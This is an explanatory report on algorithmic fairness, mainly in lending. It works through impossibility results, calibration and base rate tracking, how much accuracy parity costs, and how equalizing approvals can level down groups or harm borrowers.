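The impossibility theorem applies to exact equality, but a lender also needs to know how much inequality must remain. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an equation for the amount. It applies to any score that is calibrated over the whole population, even if it is not calibrated within each group:

miscalibration + error imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of repayers − A's share of defaulters)

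The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. Miscalibration is the difference in repayment rates between people in A and B with the same score, averaged over all scores. Error imbalance is the difference in average score between people in A and B with the same outcome, added up over repayers and defaulters. Miscalibration and error imbalance both give more weight to scores or outcomes that include many people from each group.

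The equation comes from splitting up the covariance between group and outcome, which is nonzero because the base rates differ. In the loan example, the covariance between belonging to A and repaying is 0.05. A perfect score would reflect all of this covariance through the outcomes themselves, but an imperfect score reflects only part of it, and the rest has to appear as miscalibration or error imbalance.

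The score that uses group membership has a mean squared error of 0.106. Group A supplies 62.5% of repayers and 41.7% of defaulters, and multiplying the error by this difference of 0.208 gives a total unfairness of 0.0221. All of it is error imbalance, because this score is calibrated in both groups. The score that ignores group membership has a mean squared error of 0.109 and a total of 0.0228, all of it miscalibration. The lender can exchange one kind of unfairness for the other almost one for one, but it can reduce the total only by predicting better. Halving the mean squared error would halve the total.

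Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation on COMPAS, Adult and two banking datasets. As they added features to four types of model, the measured total fell with the mean squared error, as the equation predicts. They then applied methods from two widely used fairness toolkits. Those that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other, and because they also tended to reduce accuracy, they increased the total.

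They conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, which is true of this total, with two qualifications. First, the total is a net amount, so it can be small even when the differences between groups are large. For example, if a score is too generous to A's repayers and too harsh on A's defaulters, the two imbalances partly cancel. On COMPAS, penalizing only the imbalance among reoffenders changed the imbalance among non-reoffenders so much that it reversed direction. Second, someone who cares about only one kind of unfairness may reasonably accept a larger total to reduce that kind.

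The conflict also depends on the outcome being yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case with a continuous outcome in which the conflict disappears, and their case can be retold with loans. Suppose borrowers repay anywhere from 0% to 100% of their debt. In one group 90% of borrowers repay more than half, and in the other 10% do. Among those who repay more than half, every share is equally common in both groups, and the same is true among those who repay less. The lender can tell only whether someone will repay more than half, so it predicts 75% for those who will and 25% for those who won't. One group repays 70% on average and the other 30%, yet each prediction is right on average for both groups, and two borrowers who repay the same share always get the same prediction.

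### How often is nearly equal possible?

Few banks or courts need error rates to match exactly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, therefore asked what becomes possible if the groups may differ by a few points. They first considered false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy, and derived a formula for the share of all conceivable pairs of error rates that would be acceptable. With tolerance t and base-rate gap d, the share is:

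4t ÷ d − 4t² ÷ d²

For a tolerance of 5 points and a gap of 20 points, as in the loan example, the formula gives 75%. This figure is less generous than it sounds because it counts every mathematically possible combination of error rates, including those of useless classifiers and those that no classifier could achieve with the available signal.

Precision is harder to equalize than accuracy, and it is the measure that matters to someone with a limited number of loans or interviews to give out. Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for equalizing it, so they counted solutions by computer. When they allowed the groups to differ by up to 5 points in precision and in both error rates, they found solutions at base-rate gaps of up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20. Solutions were more common when base rates were near 50% and when precision was high.

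They then looked for such solutions in five real datasets, covering school exams, student performance, loan defaults, diabetes and US census data. Selection represents receiving something scarce, such as a loan or a job interview, so it counts as a benefit. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups, a computer searched for a set of people whose selection would meet all three tolerances, with precision kept at 70%, meaning that three in ten of those selected were mistakes. In 29 of the 32 combinations, it found such a set for at least one selection size.

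| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Gap | Share of people who could be selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, by sex | 44% and 49% | 4 points | Any |
| Mathematics exam, rural and urban | 40% and 28% | 12 points | 5–90% |
| Travel time, by race | 49% to 69% | 21 points | 5–55% |
| Diabetes, by sex | 90% and 45% | 45 points | 5–10% |
| German exam, rural and urban | 27% and 9% | 18 points | None |

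These results show less than they seem to, because the search used everyone's true outcome. It could pick exactly the right mixture of correct and mistaken selections, but a lender has to choose before it knows who will repay. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that makes such selections remains an open problem.

The loan example shows what a real signal allows. With cutoffs of 1.80 for A and 1.92 for B, the lender keeps all three differences below 5 points despite a base-rate gap of 20:

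| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 57.9% | 53.2% |
| False positive rate | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Precision | 94.2% | 89.3% |
| Selection rate (benefit) | 30.8% | 17.9% |

The lender achieves this near-equality by approving only the safest applicants, among whom precision is high in both groups. But it refuses more than 40% of the people who would repay, and its overall accuracy falls from 85.1% to 80.6%. A lender with few loans to give might lose little, since it would have had to refuse many of those people anyway, but one with enough money for everyone who would repay loses many good loans.

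Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score nearly satisfies all three conditions, either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The findings of Bell and colleagues are compatible with this result because the theorem describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, and 5 points can be a large tolerance. The theorem also requires calibration at every score, while Bell and colleagues look only at the precision of positive decisions.

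### Which criterion does fairness require?

If no score can satisfy every criterion, perhaps some of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven of them and argues that only calibration within groups can be such a requirement. In his thought experiment, everyone is randomly assigned a coin and one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. In the basic version, the prediction brings no benefit or burden, but Hedden argues that adding either would make no difference.

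| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The predictor is as accurate as possible, and it does not use the rooms to make its predictions. Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Yet it violates every criterion on his list except calibration, even though the rooms have equal base rates. The error rates differ only because the coins in the second room are harder to predict. He argues that if even one fair predictor violates a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion. He also gives a reason in favour of calibration. If a score of 40% meant a 50% chance for one group and a 30% chance for another, anyone relying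 on it would have to interpret it differently depending on a person's group.

Critics question whether the rooms can stand in for race or sex. Hertweck and three colleagues replied to Hedden that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints, as she summarizes in *People are not coins* (2023). Lazar and Stone hold a related view, described in Deborah Hellman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that using a model as it stands is unfair when past injustice is the reason it predicts poorly for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. In the rooms example, no past injustice makes predictions worse for one group.

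Hedden accepts that his example with coins is unrealistic, and that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. The disagreement is over whether a requirement of fairness must hold for every conceivable prediction. If so, a single counterexample is enough to refute a proposed requirement, but if requirements can depend on a group's history, the coins don't settle what a bank or a court must do to be fair.

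Calibration has weaknesses of its own. A lender could ignore the signal and score everyone in B at 30%, and the score would be perfectly calibrated. If the lender approved only people with scores above 50%, nobody in B would get a loan. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. Calibration can also conflict with treatment parity, since the lender in the loan example can calibrate its score in both groups only by using group membership. Between the two, Hedden would be inclined to give up treatment parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an objection from Hu, who points out that a score calibrated for men and women may be miscalibrated for other groups the same people belong to. Only a perfectly accurate score is calibrated for every possible group.

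Hellman argued in 2020 for paying attention to the balance between false positives and false negatives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her argument, a court that sets a cutoff has to judge how much worse it is to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one, and fairness requires it to weigh these errors the same way for Black and white defendants. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between the two groups, the court may be weighing the errors differently, but the difference doesn't prove this, because the ratio also depends on base rates.

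The loan example supports her point. Under the most accurate rule, the lender gives both mistakes equal weight in both groups, but the ratio of wrong approvals to wrong refusals still differs. Per 1,000 applicants, the lender wrongly approves 79 people and wrongly refuses 79 in A, while in B it wrongly approves 54 and wrongly refuses 85.

How much each error matters also depends on what the decision leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a risk score with more false positives among Black prisoners. This seems unfair to them if a high score keeps them in prison, but not if it brings them helpful services.

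In 2022, Eva proposed a different criterion, base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. In the loan example, A's average score would have to be 20 points higher than B's. Eva appeals to the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives airport security as a counterexample. Passengers differ in risk, but everyone's bags are scanned, and many people regard this equal treatment as fair.

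Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. A calibrated score always meets this requirement, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate, but a score can also meet it without being calibrated. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, give an example with two groups whose base rates are two-thirds and one-third. If everyone in the first group scores five-sixths and everyone in the second scores one-half, the averages differ by the right amount, but every score is too high by one-sixth.

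A weaker requirement might have been compatible with equal errors. Stewart and colleagues proved that it is not, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. If repayers average y and defaulters average x in both groups, the selection identity from equalized odds carries over to scores:

gap in average scores = base-rate gap × (y − x)

Base rate tracking requires the gap between the groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates, so y − x must be 1, which means perfect prediction. In the loan example, the score that ignores group membership has equal errors in both groups, with y − x = 0.545. Its average is 45.5% in A and 34.5% in B, a difference of 11 points, but base rate tracking requires a difference of 20.

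Stewart and colleagues also state the theorem for a ratio version of base rate tracking, which requires each group's average score to be the same multiple of its base rate. This version has an exception they do not mention. If every defaulter scores 0% and every repayer scores 50%, each group's average is half its base rate, and the two groups' errors are equal too. The exception does not apply if any defaulter scores above 0%, so anyone who regards equalized odds as a requirement of fairness generally has to reject both forms of base rate tracking along with calibration.

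## How much accuracy does parity cost, and what sets the price?

In the loan example, approving the same share of both groups lowers the lender's overall accuracy from 85.1% to about 82.4%. No rule with equal approval rates does better, and the lender needs a separate cutoff for each group to reach that accuracy. The loss in accuracy would change with the base-rate gap, the number of applicants near the cutoff, the group sizes, and whether the lender may use group membership.

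### Why the best rule has a cutoff for each group

Suppose the lender approves 38% of each group. It makes the fewest mistakes by approving the 38% most likely to repay in each group. Otherwise it would reject an applicant more likely to repay than one it approved, and swapping the two would raise accuracy without changing the approval rate. Each group therefore has its own cutoff, and the lender only has to find the shared approval rate that gives the highest accuracy.

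*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves this for courts that decide whom to detain before trial. Here the positive decision, detention, is a burden. If a defendant would commit a violent crime with probability p, and detaining someone does as much harm as c violent crimes, then the expected net benefit of detaining that defendant is p − c, measured in violent crimes. A court with no fairness constraint should therefore detain everyone whose risk is above c, whatever their race. A court that must detain equal shares of each race needs different cutoffs for each, for example 20% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants.

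Equalizing false positive rates also leads to a separate risk cutoff for each group. Without a cutoff, a court detains some low-risk defendants while releasing some riskier ones. If it swaps some of them, fewer of the people it detains are harmless, so it can detain more people before its false positive rate returns to the old level. The number of harmless people in detention is then the same as before, so all the additional detainees are people who would have offended. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022) calculates that, for jail-or-release decisions, cutoffs of 0.51 for African American defendants and 0.44 for Caucasian defendants give both groups a false positive rate of 30%.

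Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, reach a similar rule by treating fairness as a second prediction problem: guessing applicants' groups from the lender's decisions alone. If every approved applicant is guessed to be in A and every refused one in B, the balanced error rate of these guesses is (1 − selection gap) ÷ 2. It is 38.5% under the most accurate rule and 50% under parity, the same as guessing by coin toss. The lender wants to predict repayment with few errors while keeping this second error rate high. Menon and Williamson show that the best compromise compares each person's probability of repayment with a cutoff that may differ from person to person. If the lender knows everyone's group, this reduces to one cutoff per group.

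### How far each cutoff moves

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) gives the cutoffs explicitly. Approving an applicant who would repay with probability η, rather than refusing her, adds 2η − 1 correct decisions on average. It also raises her group's selection rate, and the increase is larger for a smaller group because each person is a larger share of it.

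Let t be the number of points of accuracy that the lender gives up to close the last point of the selection gap. In the group with the higher selection rate, an approval is worthwhile only if 2η − 1 is greater than t divided by the group's share of all applicants. In the other group, an approval helps to close the gap, so the same amount counts in its favour. Solving for η gives:

cutoff in the group with more approvals = ½ + t ÷ (2 × group's share)

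cutoff in the group with fewer approvals = ½ − t ÷ (2 × group's share)

(A corollary in the paper leaves out the 2 in these shifts, but the theorem behind it implies the 2, and the paper's version for more than two groups includes it.)

The two groups in the loan example each have a share of one half, so both cutoffs move by t. Parity requires t = 0.229:

| | Most accurate rule: A | Most accurate rule: B | Parity: A | Parity: B |
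|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on the probability of repayment | 50% | 50% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Cutoff on the signal | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.49 | 0.93 |
| Selection rate (benefit) | 50.0% | 26.9% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 86.1% | 81.3% | 83.4% |

The lender now refuses an applicant in A with a 70% chance of repaying but lends to an applicant in B with a 30% chance. Out of 1,000 applicants in A, 119 lose their loans. About 74 of them would have repaid and 45 would have defaulted, so the lender makes 29 more mistakes. Out of 1,000 applicants in B, 111 gain loans, of whom 42 will repay and 69 will default, which adds 27 mistakes. The total is 56 more mistakes per 2,000 applicants, which lowers accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

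Having paid for equal benefit, the lender can add equal accuracy for only about a tenth of a point more.

With more than two groups, each group has its own cutoff, which moves by that group's t divided by twice its share. Zeng and colleagues show that the values of t add up to zero. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends the analysis to approximate parity among many groups, including groups defined by combinations of features such as race and sex.

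### Why the last points cost most

A lender that accepts some inequality can stop partway. For each selection gap, the table gives the most accurate rule in the loan example:

| Selection gap | Cutoff in A | Cutoff in B | Overall accuracy | Points lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.1 points | 50% | 50% | 85.13% | – |
| 20 points | 53% | 47% | 85.08% | 0.05 |
| 15 points | 59% | 41% | 84.77% | 0.31 |
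| 10 points | 64% | 36% | 84.20% | 0.57 |
| 5 points | 69% | 31% | 83.39% | 0.81 |
| 0 points | 73% | 27% | 82.35% | 1.04 |

The first changes toward parity barely reduce accuracy because they affect applicants with about a 50% chance of repaying, and the lender is about as likely to be right whether it approves or refuses them. Near parity, the lender is refusing people with a 73% chance of repaying and approving people with a 27% chance, and each such decision loses nearly half a correct decision on average. Closing half of the gap loses only about a quarter as much accuracy as closing all of it.

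Zeng and colleagues prove that the curve always bends this way, both for gaps in selection rates and for gaps in true or false positive rates. It does so because a lender can mix rules. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between a rule with a gap of 10 points and a rule with no gap, it gets a gap of 5 points and the average of the two accuracies. The best rule with a gap of 5 points must be at least as accurate as this mixture. Each further point cut from the gap therefore lowers the best achievable accuracy by at least as much as the point before.

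At one point on the curve, the lender uses the same signal cutoff for both groups, because probability cutoffs of 60% in A and 40% in B both correspond to a signal of 1.21. This satisfies equalized odds, with a selection gap of 13.4 points and an accuracy of 84.6%. Narrowing the gap by the first 10 points thus lowers accuracy by half a point, and applicants in B no longer need a stronger signal than applicants in A. To narrow the gap further, the lender has to accept weaker signals from B than from A.

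### What sets the price

The base-rate gap has the largest effect on how much accuracy is lost. If B's base rate were 40% instead of 30%, parity would lower accuracy by 0.7 points, a quarter of the loss at 30%. If it were 20%, the loss would be 6.2 points. The loss grows roughly with the square of the gap, because with a wider gap the lender has to change more decisions and each change lowers accuracy more.

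In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the base-rate gap on photographs of celebrities. Their model predicts whether a person is smiling, which is neither a benefit nor a burden, and the groups are men and women. They resampled the photographs to change only the gap, keeping the overall share of smiling people, the share of each sex and the number of photographs fixed. They compared an ordinary model with one trained by their method, FairSplit, which sorts the model's internal features into two sets and withholds the set most closely tied to sex from the classifier. They measured performance by average precision, which is high when a model ranks the actual positives above the others and does not depend on any one cutoff.

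| Base-rate gap | Average precision, ordinary model | Average precision, FairSplit | Cost | Selection gap, ordinary model | Selection gap, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 97.5 | 96.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 15 points | 97.5 | 96.4 | 1.1 | 14.4 points | 6.6 points |
| 25 points | 97.6 | 95.3 | 2.3 | 24.7 points | 12.6 points |
| 35 points | 97.8 | 93.9 | 3.9 | 35.4 points | 17.4 points |
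| 45 points | 98.0 | 91.3 | 6.7 | 45.7 points | 20.3 points |

Tripling the base-rate gap from 15 to 45 points multiplied the loss of accuracy by six, although FairSplit closed only about half of the selection gap in both cases. Full parity would have reduced accuracy more, and another method might have reduced it less.

A model can also close part of a gap without losing accuracy. In a second task, predicting which celebrities had been labeled attractive, the base-rate gap was 40 points, but the ordinary model's selection gap was 52.8. Adversarial debiasing cut the selection gap to 45.9 points with no loss of average precision. The ordinary model had exaggerated the difference between the groups. The most accurate lender does the same, with a selection gap of 23 points where the base-rate gap is 20. Reducing its selection gap to 20 points lowers its accuracy by only 0.05 points.

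A weak signal leaves many applicants near the cutoff, with a chance of repaying close to 50%, so the lender loses little accuracy by changing its decisions about them. If the average signals of repayers and defaulters were only 1.2 apart instead of 2, the most accurate rule would have a wider selection gap, 30 points, yet closing it would reduce accuracy by only 2.2 points. With a perfect signal, no applicant is near the cutoff, and every change turns a correct decision into a mistake. Parity then reduces accuracy by 10 points, which is the lowest error rate the base-rate gap allows under parity. Better prediction makes the lender more accurate with or without parity, but it also increases the accuracy lost to parity.

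Group sizes determine which group the added mistakes fall on. If B made up only a fifth of applicants, its cutoff would move four times as far as A's. A's cutoff would rise to 58% and B's would fall to 17%, and the lender would approve 46% of each group. Parity would then lower overall accuracy by 1.7 points, less than with groups of equal size. But accuracy in B would fall from 86.1% to 78.9%, while accuracy in A would barely change.

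Parity reduces accuracy much more if the lender is not allowed to use group membership. In the loan example, any rule based on the signal alone satisfies equalized odds, so it can reach parity only by approving repayers and defaulters at the same rate. The most accurate way to do that is to refuse everyone, which is right 60% of the time. Even if the groups' approval rates could differ by 5 points, accuracy would fall to about 70%, compared with 83.4% for a lender that uses group membership.

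Real applications contain other clues, such as a postcode, and a rule can use them to guess the group. Let g be the probability, judged from an applicant's other features, that she belongs to A. Zeng and colleagues show that the best rule without group membership has the cutoff:

½ + (t ÷ 2) × (g ÷ A's share − (1 − g) ÷ B's share)

If the features reveal the group with certainty, this gives the same two cutoffs as before. If they reveal it imperfectly, an applicant in B who resembles applicants in A faces a higher cutoff than others in B. The lender complies with a ban on using group membership, but its cutoffs still depend on its best guess of that membership.

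According to Menon and Williamson, the accuracy lost to parity depends on how closely the probability of a positive outcome aligns with the probability of belonging to a group. In the loan example, the two align completely when the lender sees only the signal, because the applicants most likely to repay are also the most likely to belong to A. The lender therefore cannot favour B without also favouring applicants who are more likely to default.

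### Measured prices

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records from Broward County to compare detention rules with and without fairness constraints. Detention is a burden on the people selected. They found that meeting earlier definitions of fairness could substantially reduce public safety, and that maximizing safety alone could produce stark racial disparities. They measured the effect of the constraints by violent crime prevented and the cost of detention, so their results do not translate directly into accuracy.

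Accuracy has often fallen less in other settings. Darapaneni and colleagues cite 2021 work by Rodolfa and colleagues, which found that adjusting a model's decisions after training usually reduced accuracy only slightly in criminal justice, education and housing programmes. Darapaneni and colleagues also simulated high-risk labels, which are a burden, and equalized error rates rather than selection rates. Lowering the second group's cutoff from 50% to 30% brought its false positive rate to 26.9%, close to the first group's 26.7%. Overall accuracy fell from 75.1% to 72.9%, and the share of high-risk labels that were correct in the second group fell from 68.5% to 53.9%.

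About half of that loss was avoidable. Darapaneni and colleagues moved only one group's cutoff, but applying any single signal cutoff to both groups would have equalized their error rates. With average signals 1.2 apart, which roughly reproduces the simulation's error rates, the best shared cutoff lowers accuracy by about 1.1 points instead of 2.2.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested ThresholdOptimizer, a method in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn that takes a trained model's scores and chooses cutoffs for each group. The eight evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care, school mathematics and a benchmark collection. The benchmark reuses the law school data, so there are seven independent sources. For each dataset, Narla used up to three types of model and applied the method once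 to equalize selection rates and once to equalize error rates.

Five of the evaluations report the change in accuracy under statistical parity:

- On the law school data, where a positive prediction means passing the bar exam and counts as a benefit, all three models closed about 96% of the selection gap. Two of them lost 15 to 16 points of accuracy, but the third, a random forest, lost only 1.
- On the health care data, where a positive prediction concerns the use of medical services and could bring a patient extra care, the models lost 7 to 13 points.
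- On the school data, where being predicted to do well is a benefit, two of the models lost about 8 points each, and one of these ended with a wider selection gap than before.
- On COMPAS, where a positive prediction is a burden, and on the census income data, where it is a benefit, no model lost more than 3.5 points.

These losses overstate parity's effect on accuracy by an unknown amount. ThresholdOptimizer set cutoffs to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on positives and on negatives, while the original models used the standard cutoff of 50%. That change can lower accuracy even without a parity requirement. In the loan example, maximizing balanced accuracy alone would give both groups a signal cutoff of 1 and lower overall accuracy by a point. Narla acknowledges the problem but did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects. For the same reason,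 the random forest's small loss on the law school data is weak evidence that parity can be achieved with almost no loss of accuracy.

The method helped most where the selection gap was large. Of the 14 model-dataset combinations that started with a gap above 20 points, 9 ended with a smaller gap. Of the 4 that started below 5 points, 3 ended with a larger gap. On the farm loans, for example, one model's gap between types of business grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Narla recommends measuring the gap before trying to correct it.

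Most of the failures at large gaps came from very small groups. Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates, however few people they contained. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so changing one prediction could move a group's rate from 0% to 100%. For one COMPAS model, the gap appeared to grow from 54.5 to 71.4 points, but among groups with at least 30 people, which included 1,227 of the 1,235 defendants, it shrank from 38.5 to 18.7 points. With this minimum size, 13 of the 14 combinations improved. The other, a random forest on the school data, improved when Narla chose its cutoffs on records not used to train the model.

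How much of a gap the method closed also depended on the criterion. On the school data, it closed 64% of one model's error-rate gap when it aimed at equal error rates, but only 9% of that model's selection gap when it aimed at equal selection rates. On the health care data, it closed 81% of another model's selection gap but only 12% of its error-rate gap. Each figure comes from a run that aimed at that criterion, so the results show which kind of equality was easier to reach in each case, but do not measure how much pursuing one worsened the other.

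In the consumer loan data, a positive prediction is a prediction of default, which is a burden to the borrower. One model originally flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest, although they defaulted only 1.4 times as often. After the adjustment, the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the share of borrowers flagged rose from under 4% overall to about 40% in every income quarter, twice the actual default rate. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would have missed this increase, much of which probably came from the switch to balanced accuracy.

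## Can equal benefit leave a group worse off?

Yes, because a lender can equalize approval rates by approving fewer people or by giving people loans that will harm them. Whether equal approval rates help a group depends on how the lender equalizes them and on what happens to people after the decision.

### Raising one group, lowering the other, or both

In the loan example, where approval is a benefit, the lender can reach parity by raising B's approval rate, lowering A's, or changing both.

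| How the lender closes the gap | A approved | B approved | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it open | 50.0% | 26.9% | 85.1% |
| Raises B only | 50.0% | 50.0% | 80.1% |
| Lowers A only | 26.9% | 26.9% | 80.3% |
| Moves both | 38.1% | 38.1% | 82.4% |

Moving both groups reduces accuracy the least and hardly changes the total number of loans, which falls from 769 to 762 per 2,000 applicants. If the lender has money for only that many, it funds the extra loans in B with money it would have lent in A.

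A lender with plenty of money has no such reason to refuse more people in A. It could approve 38.1% of B and still approve 50.0% of A. It would then be right 83.8% of the time, which is more often than under parity, but the approval rates would still differ by 12 points.

### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers call it levelling down when a better-off group loses something and nobody else gains. They use it as an objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters, because on that view such a loss is an improvement. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply the objection to fair classifiers in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*.

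They imagine a clinic using a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer. A high-risk label is a benefit because it leads to follow-up care, and the system misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The clinic can catch more cancers among Black patients by labeling more of them high-risk, but this also causes more false alarms. At some point, further false alarms become unacceptable, and part of the gap remains. The clinic could close the rest by missing more cancers among white patients, but that would not help any Black patient.

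The law has sometimes accepted equality of this kind. In 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. Black residents gained nothing from the closure. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such remedies also damage solidarity between groups.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified, but they think the reasons for it rarely apply to classifiers, whose developers seldom ask who is made worse off when a gap closes. Levelling down may be justified when it removes an unfair advantage in competition for something scarce, such as funding for college sports. It can also serve as a temporary protest, as when a county in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry.

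To see how often the better-off group loses, they ran the Fairlearn toolkit's introductory example on the Adult data, where a prediction of high income is a benefit. They equalized selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the method raised the lower group's rate and lowered the higher group's rate. This shows that the better-off group commonly loses, but it doesn't show that the loss was unnecessary.

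They therefore tried a different constraint, a minimum selection rate for every group. As they raised the minimum, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, which did not change. Reaching parity this way reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did. They report these results on the training data, which shows that such rules exist but not how well the rules would work on new people.

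Other evidence comes closer to pure levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, where most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering every group's average rate. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) used real ads for opportunities, which benefit the people who see them, to test a system that Meta adopted under a legal settlement. The system improved the settlement's measures of equality but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads.

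*Yielding Fairness* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ranking, where passing is the favourable decision. The paper counts a rejected candidate as having an objection if a harm-based rule would have passed that candidate within the same budget. Penalising the gap between groups narrowed the gap in 144 test settings, but in 137 of them the level of objections rose for at least one group.

Setting a minimum benefit for each group keeps equal benefit from leaving any group worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, so the better-off group can't be leveled down. Preferred impact also sets a minimum, which is the benefit each group would get under parity.

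### When a stricter constraint lowers both groups

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that tightening a parity constraint can make both groups and whoever uses the classifier worse off. They treat a positive label as a benefit and define a group's welfare as the share of its members who receive one.

The classifier is a support vector machine, which draws a straight boundary through the data and labels everyone on one side positive. Optimizing this boundary while counting how many people in each group fall on each side is hard, so developers often use a substitute that in effect limits the difference between the two groups' average distances from the boundary.

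The substitute can improve while both groups lose positive labels. Suppose three people in one group are at distances of +4, +1 and −2 from the classifier's boundary, and three in another are at +1, −2 and −2. The averages are +1 and −1, and the classifier gives positive labels to two people in the first group and one in the second. With a new boundary, the distances are +2, −1 and −1 in the first group and all −1 in the second. The difference between the averages falls from 2 to 1, but each group loses one positive label.

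As the constraint tightens, the classifier's decision boundary shifts and tilts. A small shift may change nobody's label, even though the classifier fits the data less well. A larger shift changes people's labels one at a time, and the constraint does not ensure that these changes help the worse-off group. On the Adult data, Hu and Chen found that the welfare of men and women did not rise or fall steadily as they tightened the constraint, and some stricter settings left both groups worse off than looser ones.

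The loan example shows that both groups can lose even when the constraint uses actual selection rates. Suppose the lender may not use group membership and sees only the signal. The most accurate rule for each permitted gap is then:

| Largest permitted selection gap | A approved | B approved | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 45.1% | 31.6% | 84.6% |
| 10 points | 27.7% | 17.7% | 79.5% |
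| 5 points | 12.9% | 7.9% | 69.9% |
| 0 points | 0% | 0% | 60.0% |

Each step towards parity takes loans away from both groups, until the lender approves nobody.

Separate cutoffs protect the worse-off group from this outcome. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that if a lender sets the best cutoff for each group, giving parity more weight never lowers the worse-off group's approval rate, though it can lower the other group's.

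### When a loan harms the borrower

A borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the lender had refused the loan, though this report has so far counted every approval as a benefit. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models this effect, using credit scores as a measure of well-being.

In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, while a refusal leaves it unchanged. For a borrower who repays with probability ρ:

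expected change in score = 75 × ρ − 150 × (1 − ρ)

A borrower's score rises on average only if ρ, the probability of repayment, is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs ρ to be at least 80% to break even. If it maximizes profit, it therefore approves only people whose scores will rise on average. Parity can push the cutoff for the group with fewer approvals below two-thirds, and each loan to someone below two-thirds lowers that group's average score in expectation.

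Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's score against the share of the group that the bank approves. This outcome curve starts at zero and rises as the bank approves the safest applicants. It peaks where the next borrower has a two-thirds chance of repaying, and then it falls, eventually below zero. They compare each point on the curve with the result of maximizing profit:

- Relative improvement means that the group's average score rises by more than it would under profit maximization.
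- Relative harm means that the group does worse than under profit maximization, even if its average score still rises.
- Active harm means that the group's average score falls.

With the same score changes, group B in the loan example has this outcome curve:

| Point on B's curve | B approved | Average change in B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 20.4% | +9.3 |
| Most accurate rule | 26.9% | +8.0 |
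| Parity by moving both groups | 38.1% | +0.8 |
| Start of active harm | 38.9% | 0 |
| Parity by raising B only | 50.0% | −11.9 |

The lender in the loan example treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so it is less strict than the bank and is already past the peak before it aims for parity. Parity then gives B more loans but wipes out nearly all of its average gain in credit score. Raising B to A's level, which avoids levelling down, does B the most harm. Group A gets fewer loans under parity, but its average gain rises slightly, from 19.7 to 20.9 points, because most of the people the lender stops approving had less than a two-thirds chance of repaying, and loans to such people lower scores on average.

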